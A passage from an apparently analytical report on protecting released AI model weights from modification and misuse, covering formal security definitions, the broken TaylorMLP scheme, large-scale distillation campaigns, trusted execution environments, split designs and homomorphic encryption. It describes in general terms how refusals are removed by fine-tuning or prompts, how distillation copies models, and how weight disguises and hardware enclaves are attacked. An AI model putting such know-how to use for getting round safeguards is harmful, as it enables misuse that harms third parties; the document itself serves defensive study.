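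Other readers accepted that some locks were needed but thought copyright licences should not be used to decide which. Legislators have begun to address owners' access directly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair*, 13 American states now have right-to-repair laws, which manufacturers have long resisted, partly for product safety reasons.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

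A protected copy of a model resembles a TiVo in that the technology would prevent modification even if the developer's licence permitted every kind of change. The developer would also keep an ordinary version that it could go on changing, which is the inequality that the Foundation objects to. The exception for software that nobody can change would therefore not apply.

TiVo withheld much less than a developer who hides a model's weights. Anyone could read TiVo's version of Linux, alter it and run the result on another computer, but people can do none of this with hidden weights. Torvalds's defence of locked hardware depends on these freedoms, and so does the Vizio ruling, which requires Vizio to supply code that people can reuse elsewhere. Neither side in the TiVo dispute thought a company could withhold source code and still comply with the licence, so a developer cannot cite Torvalds's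 acceptance of locked devices as a precedent for calling a protected copy of a model open source.

The closer AI equivalent of a TiVo would be a household robot that runs only weights signed by its manufacturer, even though the same weights are freely available online. If the manufacturer also released the code and data information that the Open Source Initiative requires, the model could count as open source despite the lock on the robot. Such a lock could be worthwhile because it would stop an owner from installing a badly retrained model in a machine that moves around other people. But anyone could still download the weights, remove the refusals on another computer and ask the model for help with a computer attack.

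TiVo could publish its source code because altered copies on other machines did not threaten its recorders. An AI developer worried about misuse wants no altered copy to exist anywhere. That requires withholding the weights or publishing them in a form that resists retraining, and either measure goes well beyond what TiVo did.

The compromises that work for devices are also harder to apply to a model. An engineer can lock a machine's safety functions in their own program because they are separate from the features an owner wants to change. A model's trained refusals are spread through the same weights as its other abilities, so a developer has no obvious part to lock while leaving the rest open.

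## Formal security goals and software that disguises weights

A developer who cannot lock a model's refusals separately can try to publish a file that gives the same answers as the original model without revealing the model's weights. Several research groups have proposed software that does this on an ordinary computer, but they usually describe only informally what an attacker should be unable to do. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Xin Yang and colleagues gave exact definitions of these security goals, adapted from cryptography.

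### Five algorithms and a correctness condition

Yang and colleagues define a weight release scheme as a set of five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Training data, D | The original weights, W |
| Run | W and a user's input, x | An answer, y |
| KGen | Nothing | A secret key, sk, for the developer and a public key, pk, for users |
| Release | sk and W | The released form of the weights, W′ |
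| Run′ | pk, W′ and x | An answer, y′ |

Train and Run describe any ordinary model. Release disguises the weights, and Run′ is the program people use at home. Many schemes need no keys, so in those KGen does nothing.

A scheme is correct if the released form gives the same answers as the original. Models involve some randomness and rounding, so the definition asks only that the answers be close. Same(a, b) means that the distance between a and b is below a threshold that suits the model. For a random input x, a correct scheme satisfies

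Pr[Same(Run′(pk, W′, x), Run(W, x))] = 1.

### Three things an attacker should not be able to do

The paper defines each security goal as a game, which in cryptography means an imagined experiment that an attacker either wins or loses. The attacker, A, receives what a user would receive and tries to produce something forbidden. The attacker's advantage, Adv(A), measures how often A succeeds, and a scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε, a negligibly small number.

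In the weight recovery game, A receives pk and W′ and outputs a guess, W\*, at the original weights. The goal is

Adv(A) = Pr[Same(W\*, W)] ≤ ε.

Yang and colleagues consider this a weak guarantee. A guess that just misses the threshold counts as a failed attack, even if the resulting model works as well as the original. The definition is more useful for rejecting schemes, since one that doesn't meet even this standard is plainly insecure.

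The efficient inference game applies to schemes that make Run′ much slower than Run on purpose, so that people can try a model but must ask the developer for a fast version. Here A also receives an input x and must produce the answer, y\*, for less than the released form would cost to run. The goal is

Adv(A) = Pr[Same(y\*, Run′(pk, W′, x))] ≤ ε, for every A whose cost is below Cost(Run′(pk, W′, x)).

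An attacker can win this game without learning a single original weight, for example by quantising W′ so that it runs faster.

The leakage game is adapted from a standard test for encryption, in which an eavesdropper must not be able to tell which of two known messages a coded text contains. The developer trains two different sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, on the same data and releases one of them, chosen at random. A sees both originals and the released form, and guesses which original it came from. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the goal is

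Adv(A) = 2 × |Pr[A guesses correctly] − ½| ≤ ε.

This advantage is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

A scheme that achieves the efficient inference goal or the leakage goal also prevents weight recovery. Yang and colleagues prove this by showing that any attacker who can recover the weights can be used to build a second attacker who defeats either of the other two goals.

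For efficient inference, B uses A to recover W and then computes Run(W, x). By correctness, the result matches the answer from Run′. B's computation consists of the recovery and one ordinary run, which the proof assumes together take far less computation than Run′. B therefore wins whenever A does, so A's advantage is at most B's and must be negligible if B's is. The assumption about computation is demanding because A must recover the whole model with less computation than the released form uses for one answer. A much slower recovery would still be useful to a real attacker, who could recover the weights once and then run the model efficiently any number of times.

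For leakage, B runs A to recover the weights and compares them with W₀. B guesses W₀ if they match and W₁ otherwise. If A succeeds with probability p, B is right whenever A succeeds and about half the time when A fails, so its overall probability of being right is p + (1 − p)/2 = ½ + p/2. Putting this into the formula gives B an advantage of p, the same as A's.

None of these goals directly requires that users be unable to modify the model. Yang and colleagues mention unintended modification as something a scheme might also aim to prevent, but do not define it. Hiding the weights would not necessarily prevent modification, because a released form could conceal every original weight and still let users train a small set of extra numbers alongside them, much like an adapter alongside W.

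A definition of resistance to modification would have to specify which changes count, such as making the model answer requests it used to refuse while keeping its other abilities. It would also have to limit the attacker's spending, because anyone with enough money can train a new model from scratch. Researchers who train open weights to resist harmful fine-tuning test for a similar kind of resistance in experiments, but nobody has proved that a model has it.

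### TaylorMLP

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, proposed a scheme called TaylorMLP, which Yang and colleagues chose as their test case. It disguises part of a language model's MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one table of weights, passes each result through a fixed curve called an activation function, and multiplies again by a second table. The i-th number in its output is

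yᵢ = ⟨Wᵢ, Act(z + b)⟩ + cᵢ.

Here z is the result of the first multiplication, Act is the activation function, and Wᵢ is a row of the second table. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The offsets b and c are also learned in training. TaylorMLP withholds W, b and c.

It replaces them using a Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a smooth curve near a chosen point by adding up powers. Near zero, for example, the curve eᶻ is close to 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6. At z = 0.5 the true value is 1.6487. Two terms of the series give 1.5, three give 1.625 and four give 1.6458. TaylorMLP expands the activation function in this way around a point z₀ and multiplies the weights into the coefficients. The user's computer then calculates

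yᵢ ≈ ⟨Θᵢ,₀, (z − z₀)⁰⟩ + ⟨Θᵢ,₁, (z − z₀)¹⟩ + … + ⟨Θᵢ,N, (z − z₀)ᴺ⟩.

The developer publishes z₀ and the coefficients, Θ, each of which combines a hidden weight with a quantity that depends on the hidden offsets. Wang and colleagues believed that recovering the original weights from the coefficients was infeasible. Because the approximation is most accurate near z₀, they set z₀ midway between the largest and smallest values of z that they observed on a large collection of text.

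A higher N makes the answers more accurate and the model slower. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights, of which TaylorMLP disguised 1.3 billion. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Version | Average score on four tests | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0% | 0.031 |
| TaylorMLP, N = 0 | 20.7% | 0.036 |
| TaylorMLP, N = 2 | 43.4% | 0.068 |
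| TaylorMLP, N = 4 | 44.0% | 0.134 |

The disguised model matched the original at N = 4 but took about four times as long. Two other models needed N = 8, which made one nearly four times slower and the other almost nine times slower.

The authors present this delay as a feature. A hospital could try the model on its own records without sending them to anyone and, if satisfied, apply to the developer for the real weights under a contract. The delay is a reasonable way to protect a business, but it is a poor defence against misuse because someone planning a crime can wait. At the speeds in the table, a 700-token answer takes about 94 seconds instead of 22.

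Wang and colleagues also claimed that TaylorMLP would prevent fine-tuning with adapters, which needs the original weights. To test whether outsiders could rebuild those weights, they replaced the hidden ones with random numbers and trained the model on the same four tests. Mistral-7B retrained this way averaged 7.8%, against 46.0% for the disguised version. They also tried distillation, training a damaged copy of Llama-3-8B to imitate the original's outputs, and got a model that repeated one meaningless word.

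These experiments were weak evidence of security. One of the four tests, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. The retrained Mistral-7B scored 12%, so the training had broken the model, and a better attempt might have worked far better. Neither experiment tested whether a user could change the model's behaviour without rebuilding the hidden weights, which is the question that matters for safeguards.

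Yang and colleagues later recovered more than 99.7% of the disguised weights in each of six models, for at most 22 cents of computing per model. Anyone who has the recovered weights can fine-tune them in the usual way, regardless of what the disguised form allowed.

### Lessons for designers

Yang and colleagues recommend that designers first state what the attacker knows and can do, and what the scheme must prevent. Designers should then prove that breaking the scheme would require solving a problem that mathematicians already believe is hard. TaylorMLP came with no such proof. Cryptographers working on program obfuscation seek such proofs for programs in general. Other designers use a protected chip to guard part of what a disguised model needs to run.

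A proof is not enough by itself, because it applies to an idealised scheme and the software may differ from it. The paper therefore calls for people to attack a scheme thoroughly before anyone uses it. It also calls for released models to run in the software people already use for inference, because few people may use a secure format that needs a special program.

Their most important warning is that a developer who has released a model in one format cannot easily move to another when the first one fails. A bank can replace a broken cipher on its website overnight, and the old connections are gone. But a single successful attack on a disguised model, at any later date, exposes the weights in every downloaded copy. The developer therefore needs the disguise to hold for as long as the model remains dangerous.

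### Distillation

Even a perfect disguise would not prevent distillation. A correct release gives the same answers as the original, and a distiller needs only those answers to train a second model, called the student, whose weights the distiller can modify freely. Yang and colleagues account for this in their definition of efficient inference, which limits the attacker to less computing than one run of the released form takes. Otherwise, the attacker could distil the released form into a faster model.

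Developers of hosted models already face distillation on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

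That same month, OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reported. Later campaigns appear to have been much bigger. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

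The American government has taken up the complaint. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. That week a House committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

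How much these companies owe to distillation remains in dispute. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged after the April announcements that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. Until then, the debate had rested on disclosures by the American developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Researchers interviewed in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence in Moonshot's case, and some credited the model's technical innovations. The September advisory is more specific, but its dates are not always reliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

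The campaigns show that outsiders can collect training data in bulk even while the developer is watching for them. Developers have since become better at stopping this collection. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers obtained by 90 to 99%. The three agencies advise developers to look for suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

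These defences depend on the developer running the model. When a protected copy runs on someone else's computer, the developer has no traffic to inspect, and altering the answers would violate the correctness condition for every user. A slow format such as TaylorMLP's makes each answer take longer, but a distiller can run many copies at once.

### What distillation copies well and badly

A student model does not fully replace its teacher. Models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Kratsios wrote in a passage quoted by Asia Times. Recent experiments suggest that students pick up ways of working through problems more readily than knowledge. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argued that students trained on long written-out reasoning mainly learn how to organise a solution. They could learn sound patterns of reasoning even from examples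 that began with wrong facts, so a distiller may not need to check every answer before training on it.

The training method also affects what the student learns. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a small student trained on its own attempts, which the teacher corrected. It learned to follow a step-by-step procedure without error but looked up the wrong numbers, writing 0135 where the teacher's table had 8135. A student trained with the same teacher but a different objective recalled every fact correctly but worked through an unfamiliar nested calculation in the wrong order.

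A student model can also pick up its teacher's manner but lose substance. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) trained a small Gemma model on a larger model's answers about French cooking. The student's coverage of the points on an expert checklist fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, although the correct information was in its training data. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that a distilled model chose the right answer more often, but its reasoning steps contained more factual errors, which the final scores alone would not reveal. The steps in which it proposed and weighed possible diagnoses were the least reliable.

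Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often in response to harmless prompts (20.3% against 17.7%) and showed much more stereotyping. But they leaked private information less often, in 50% of cases under one type of attack, against 97% for the ordinary models. Some good behaviour evidently survives distillation by accident, but a distiller who doesn't want it can leave refusals out of the training data or remove them from the distilled model later.

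Refusals still limit what a distiller can collect, since a refused question yields no answer to train on. This probably protects dangerous facts better than dangerous skills. If a model reliably refuses to explain how to make a particular poison, a student model has little chance to learn the recipe from it. But a student model can learn programming from millions of harmless exchanges and then use the same ability to attack a computer network.

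Distillation is also much more work than fine-tuning. Someone with open weights can remove a model's refusals by training a small adapter, whereas a distiller needs a capable model to start from, many answers from the protected model, and the computing power to train on them. A protected copy would therefore prevent most individuals from modifying the model, but not a well-funded company or government. If one of these published its distilled model's weights, anyone could modify them. Just Security cites an analysis that describes this kind of spread among Chinese developers through open-weight releases and published techniques.

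### Misuse through prompts

People can also do harm with an unmodified model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored hackers, commercial spyware vendors, criminals who ran a network of fake dating apps, and people who built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents. They all used Claude as a hosted model, without needing its weights, so a lock against modification would not have hindered them.

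Trained refusals stop some of these requests, but people find ways around them, as AISI's testers did with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When this happens on a hosted model, the developer can retrain it or add a filter for all users. On a protected copy, a prompt that gets past the refusals will keep working on every computer that has the file. The developer could prevent this only by making the copies require new keys regularly and withholding those keys until users installed a repaired version.

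Many harmful requests also look ordinary on their own. A model has no good reason to refuse to write a friendly message for a dating app, for example. The fraud becomes apparent only when someone notices that the same customer is generating thousands of these messages for invented people. Anthropic can look for such patterns because requests pass through its servers, but a developer whose model runs on the fraudster's computer never sees the requests.

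## Running protected weights inside trusted hardware

The owner of an ordinary computer can inspect any program that runs on it, so a scheme such as TaylorMLP has to hide the weights by mathematics alone. Some chips offer hardware protection through a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. A model can run in a TEE with its ordinary weights, and only software the developer has approved can access them.

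Chip makers sell TEEs mainly for cloud computing, where a hospital might process records on a rented server without letting the server's operator read them. TEEs can also protect a program from its user. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a program's owner may want to hide its internal state from the user, as a developer who releases a locked model does.

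### From an encrypted file to a running model

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the protections on a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). On such a server, a locked release could work as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key and ships the encrypted file. Anyone may copy the file, but it is useless without the key.
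2. The user starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor never gives the memory keys to the main operating system, so the user cannot read or alter the contents from outside.
3. As the virtual machine loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of its software, called a measurement, and signs a report containing it. This is attestation. The signature traces back to the chip maker, and the GPU produces a signed report of its own.
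4. The virtual machine sends the reports to a key server, which checks that they come from genuine chips and that the measurement matches approved software. If so, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
5. The approved program decrypts the weights and runs the model. The hardware encrypts everything that passes between the processor and the GPU, or from one GPU to another. The user can send in prompts and receive answers but cannot see the weights.

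TiVo's recorder also checked a fingerprint and refused to start altered software. A TEE will start whatever the owner loads, including a fine-tuning program. But that program has a different fingerprint from the approved software, so the key server withholds the key and the program can't decrypt the weights to train them.

| What the user starts | What the key server receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
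| The approved program on a genuine chip | A valid signature and an approved measurement | Sends the key |
| The same program without its request filter | A valid signature and an unknown measurement | Refuses |
| A fine-tuning program | A valid signature and an unknown measurement | Refuses |
| The approved program on an ordinary computer | No valid signature | Refuses |
| A version the developer has withdrawn | A valid signature and a measurement no longer on the list | Refuses |

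A TEE has an advantage over disguised weights because the approved program can include a filter, and anyone who removes the filter loses access to the key. The program could also cap the number of queries to slow distillation, though it would need a reliable way to keep the count across restarts.

A developer could also approve a fine-tuning program. The program might train an adapter inside the TEE, test whether the model still refuses a set of harmful requests, and discard the adapter if it doesn't. Users could then modify the model in limited ways without seeing its weights. The developer would still have to tell good changes from bad ones, and a fixed set of test requests would miss some of the bad ones.

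A measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is free of faults. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user copy its memory, the key server will still send it the key. The amount of code that has to be sound depends on the type of TEE. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) compared two Intel TEEs, SGX and TDX, and found TDX much easier to use. SGX protects a single program with a small supporting layer. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, so its users have to trust an entire operating system and the services that run on it.

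### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2, an older family of Meta models, on Intel server processors and also tested NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, used NVIDIA's newer B200. The table shows how much the protection slowed each configuration.

| Hardware | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor with SGX | Llama 2, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 4.8–6.2% |
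| One Intel processor with TDX | Llama 2, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Intel processors with TDX | Llama 2 inference | 12.1–23.8% |
| H100 | Language model inference | 4–8% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training models of just over 40 billion weights | 10–13% |

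Chrapek and colleagues report that running a model inside trusted hardware on Intel processors reduces throughput by under 10% and increases delay by under 20%. Those figures apply to a model small enough for one processor. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, needed two processors, and even with two it generated text more slowly than the average person reads.

The performance loss is smaller on GPUs. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports a loss below 7% for most typical requests on the generation that includes the H100, approaching zero for larger models.

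Larger models lose less speed because the protection slows communication but barely affects the arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid found that the time the processor takes to send the GPU one instruction rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds with protection on. In their test program, which sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they sent the instructions in a bundle, each step took only 4% longer. Large models and large batches keep the GPU busy for longer per instruction, so the fixed delay matters less.

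Unmodified software can lose 30 to 40% for the same reason, so an operator has to configure it carefully. Once that is done, speed is no longer a serious objection to running a large model in a TEE on data-centre hardware. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack, and they say they assume the guarantee holds.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google sells the nearest thing to a protected copy of a leading model. Customers can run its Gemini models in their own buildings through Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in two versions. The air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). With the connected version, customers use their own hardware and Google manages the software. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says that Gemini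 on the connected version runs inside confidential virtual machines and only on hardware configurations that Google has certified.

In August 2025 Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud and offered a preview on the connected version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). In April 2026 Google added its latest Gemini Flash models to the connected version, also as a preview. Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company, uses the service for predictive maintenance and quality control in manufacturing.

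Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced in April that customers could run Gemini through its own service (Cirrascale, 2026). Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, explained the arrangement in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model runs on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, which belongs to Cirrascale or the customer, not Google. The weights stay in memory that empties when the power goes off, and the server never writes them to disk. If someone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down and records the violation, and it must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

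The service began as a preview. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) reported that general availability was planned for late June or early July.

The hardware hides customers' prompts and answers from Google and Google's weights from customers. In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck emphasises the customer's side, saying that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted and that even the people who operate the machines cannot see or alter them. In an earlier post, NVIDIA said that the technology also secures "sensitive code in the Gemini models" against unauthorised access. Driggers was blunter, telling Network World that the model matters most to Google.

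Customers have much less freedom to change the model. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, recommends retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages in the customer's documents and adds them to the prompt. Google describes this as "eliminating the need for fine tuning or retraining the models". Buck's mention of fine-tuning data suggests that some training is possible, but neither announcement specifies which models customers may fine-tune or within what limits. Retrieval suits a bank that wants answers based on its own policies, but it is a poor substitute for training when the model is weak at something it cannot learn from the documents, such as a neglected dialect.

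These products show that companies will pay for a model they can run but not inspect, but they are weaker evidence that the weights are safe. Driggers has a product to sell, and the customers he describes are banks, research institutions and government agencies, which sign contracts and have a lot to lose. A public release would reach people who have signed no contract and whom the developer could not identify.

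### Whom the hardware protects

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses attestation for nearly the opposite purpose, to keep Apple's own staff from reading users' requests. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it sends the request to a server that Apple owns. Before sending it, the phone checks that the server is running software that Apple has published for outside researchers to inspect. Apple does not need to hide the weights from users, because users never have the machine that holds them.

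Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced an addition that stores a user's data on Google's servers and protects it across that person's devices. Both services protect the user from the company that runs the machine and could attack it, whereas a locked model has to protect its developer from the user, who runs the machine.

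This reversal is the main difficulty with using TEEs for public release. Designers of cloud TEEs assume that whoever has the machine will not attack it physically. That is usually a fair assumption about a cloud company, which keeps its servers in guarded buildings and would lose its customers if they caught it opening the hardware to read their data. Someone who downloads a model onto a home machine can attack the hardware in private for months and risks little more than the price of the machine.

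Academic researchers have published physical and side-channel attacks that defeated TEEs from leading chip makers. Intel and AMD have responded that they did not design these products to resist physical attacks. A side-channel attack infers a secret from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. Vendors defend against some side-channel attacks. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's precise timers and profiling tools do not work normally in protected mode, because NVIDIA restricts them to prevent leaks.

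The vendors' position is reasonable for the product they sell, but it conflicts with VentureBeat's description of the Cirrascale server as a vault that protects the weights even from someone with physical possession of the hardware. The server's tamper response adds to the chips' own protections and may stop a curious technician. A public description of the feature is not enough to establish whether it would stop a well-equipped laboratory.

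A successful attack also exposes more when the model has been released. Someone who breaks into one cloud server can read the data of the customers who use it, but someone who breaks into one machine running a released model exposes every copy, as with disguised weights. Selling to a thousand known customers is therefore much less risky than a public release to a million people, even if the hardware is identical.

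Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, imagine developers shipping weights as software to a billion personal devices. They propose licences that use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to tie the weights to a particular device, so that the owner cannot move them to another. Such a licence would discourage casual copying, but every determined attacker would have a device to work on.

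### Splitting a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

Most phones and laptops cannot run a large model inside their TEEs because the protected memory is too small and the processing too slow. Several groups have therefore designed systems that keep a small part of the work in the TEE and send the rest to an ordinary GPU, which the device's owner can inspect. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, the GPU does the large multiplications, which take most of the time, and the TEE does the light steps between them.

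The GPU needs some form of the weights to do its multiplications, so the TEE masks them first. Let X be the input to a layer, W the layer's weights and O the masking operation. The GPU receives O(W) and returns X·O(W). The TEE then applies a recovery operation, R, and the design is correct if

R(X·O(W)) = XW.

For example, let X = (1, 1) and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so that XW = (4, 6). The TEE multiplies the first column of W by 10 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The masked table has the rows (10, 10) and (20, 30). The GPU multiplies X by the masked table and returns (30, 40). The TEE swaps the two numbers back to get (40, 30), then divides them by 10 and 5 to get (4, 6). The GPU does all the multiplication by weights without receiving W itself.

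Stronger masks slow the computation more. The TEE could hide the weights very well by adding a separate random number to each one. If M is the table of random numbers, the GPU returns X(W + M), and the TEE has to subtract XM. Calculating XM takes as many multiplications as calculating XW, so using the GPU would save the TEE no work.

Designers therefore choose masks with a simpler structure. One method builds M from two thin tables, as LoRA does for an adapter. These tables contain far fewer random numbers than a full mask, which cuts the TEE's multiplications proportionally but leaves less randomness to hide the weights.

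Zhou and colleagues found that several of these schemes, including three from leading 2025 conferences, share a weakness that lets a device's owner build a copy that performs about as well as the protected model. They also propose two new kinds of mask. With these masks, the attacker's copy was on average no better than one built from the model's answers alone. But they tested the masks only against their existing attack, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, and do not claim that the masks are secure in general. TaylorMLP's designers had also relied on the failure of a few attacks, and others later recovered its weights.

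Another problem with using these designs to prevent modification is that Zhou and colleagues assume the device's owner records all the data that reaches the GPU but doesn't interfere with its calculations. That makes sense if the owner wants to steal a working model, but an owner who wants to change the model's behaviour has no reason to leave the calculations alone, and fully controls the GPU. To resist modification, a design would have to check the GPU's results as well as hide the weights.

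### SLIP

In *SLIP-SEC*, Microsoft researchers Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) proved that a split design can do both under certain conditions. Their method, SLIP, divides a model between a trusted party, such as a secure cloud server, and an untrusted device. It splits each table of weights into two tables that add up to the original. A standard mathematical technique ranks the patterns in the original table by strength. The trusted party keeps the strongest few, and the device gets the rest.

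The trusted party also hides the numbers it sends to the device between layers. Suppose a layer has a single weight, 5, split into 2 for the trusted party and 3 for the device, and its input is 6. The trusted party adds a random mask, say 4, and sends 10. The device multiplies this by 3 and returns 30. The trusted party has already calculated the mask's contribution, 3 × 4 = 12, and subtracts it to get 18. It then adds the result from its own share, 2 × 6 = 12, to get 30, which is 5 × 6. The actual protocol does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so the masked value reveals nothing about the input.

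Jain and colleagues call a protocol efficient if the trusted party does only a small fraction, such as one tenth, of the work it would take to run the model alone. This limit applies to work done during inference, but masking also requires work in advance. A mask hides a value perfectly only if the trusted party uses it once, and preparing the correction for each mask takes a multiplication as large as the one the device performs.

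The security proof shows that a device that follows the instructions learns nothing beyond the model's input, its output and the weights it already holds. It also shows that the trusted party, by making random checks, has only a negligible chance of accepting a wrong answer from a device that doesn't follow them. A split design needs these checks to resist modification, because they ensure that an owner who altered the device's share of the weights would get no answer.

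The proof assumes that the developer divides the model so that the device's share gives an attacker no real advantage over someone who can only send the model questions. Jain and colleagues define this condition precisely, but they call their method of choosing the split a heuristic and leave the evidence for it to experiments in a companion paper. If the device's share reveals more than they expect, the proof's guarantee does not hold.

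SLIP also lacks much of what people want from a local copy. The device has to exchange messages with the trusted party at every layer, so if that party is the developer's server, the model cannot run offline. The server also receives the user's input in readable form, so a clinic that wanted to keep patient records in the building would gain little over an ordinary hosted model. A TEE inside the user's machine could presumably be the trusted party instead, which would restore privacy but put the trusted part back in the hands of a possible attacker.

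### Trust, expiry and revocation

A locked release in a TEE depends first on the chip maker. The key server cannot check the user's machine directly, so it relies on the chip maker's signature as evidence that a real TEE produced the report. If the chip maker signed false reports or lost control of its signing keys, an attacker could obtain the weights. The developer also relies on whoever runs the key server, because an employee or intruder could expose the weights by adding one program to the approved list.

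Users have to trust the developer, whose approved program handles their prompts. They can check what the program does only if the developer publishes its code and a way to reproduce the measurement. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for language models that companies offer as services, and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. A customer with the machine on its own premises, unlike a cloud customer, can unplug the network cable so that the program cannot send data out, even if it was written to do so.

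The developer can add an expiry date by making the approved program delete the weights after, say, a month unless it obtains a new key. The developer could then make users install a repaired version of the program by removing the old version from the approved list, and could refuse keys to a type of chip after researchers find a fault in it.

Expiry requires a clock that the user cannot set back and regular contact with the key server. Some customers buy a local copy to avoid such contact. According to DataCentreNews UK, Google says that it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of its service, which reassures governments that worry about losing access in a political dispute. Google would also be unable to shut it down if one of those customers began to misuse the model. For machines that may never connect to an outside network, Cirrascale's solution is to replace the whole server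 when a new version of Gemini comes out. This is practical for a customer such as a bank, but not for people who download a model for free.

Revocation also works only on copies that still need a key. If an attacker has already extracted the weights from one machine, the stolen copy will keep running even if the developer revokes every user's key.

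## Inference under homomorphic encryption

A trusted execution environment keeps weights secret only while its chip resists attack. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, so its security depends on mathematics, no matter who owns the machine. Researchers have run language models this way, though thousands of times more slowly than usual. The model's output is also encrypted, so the method's value for a locked release depends on who can decrypt that output.

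### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

A toy scheme for single digits shows the principle. Its secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the key's owner adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001, takes the remainder and reads its last digit.

| Step | Encrypted number | Remainder | Decrypted digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 2 with noise 10 | 45 × 1,001 + 12 = 45,057 | 12 | 2 |
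| Encrypt 3 with noise 20 | 83 × 1,001 + 23 = 83,106 | 23 | 3 |
| Add the two encrypted numbers | 128,163 | 35 | 5 |
| Multiply them | 3,744,507,042 | 276 | 6 |

Anyone can do the addition and multiplication without the key, but the noise grows with each step. Suppose someone multiplies the last result by an encrypted 1 whose remainder is 21. The true product, 276 × 21 = 5,796, is larger than the key, so the remainder becomes 791 and the digit comes out as 1 instead of 6.

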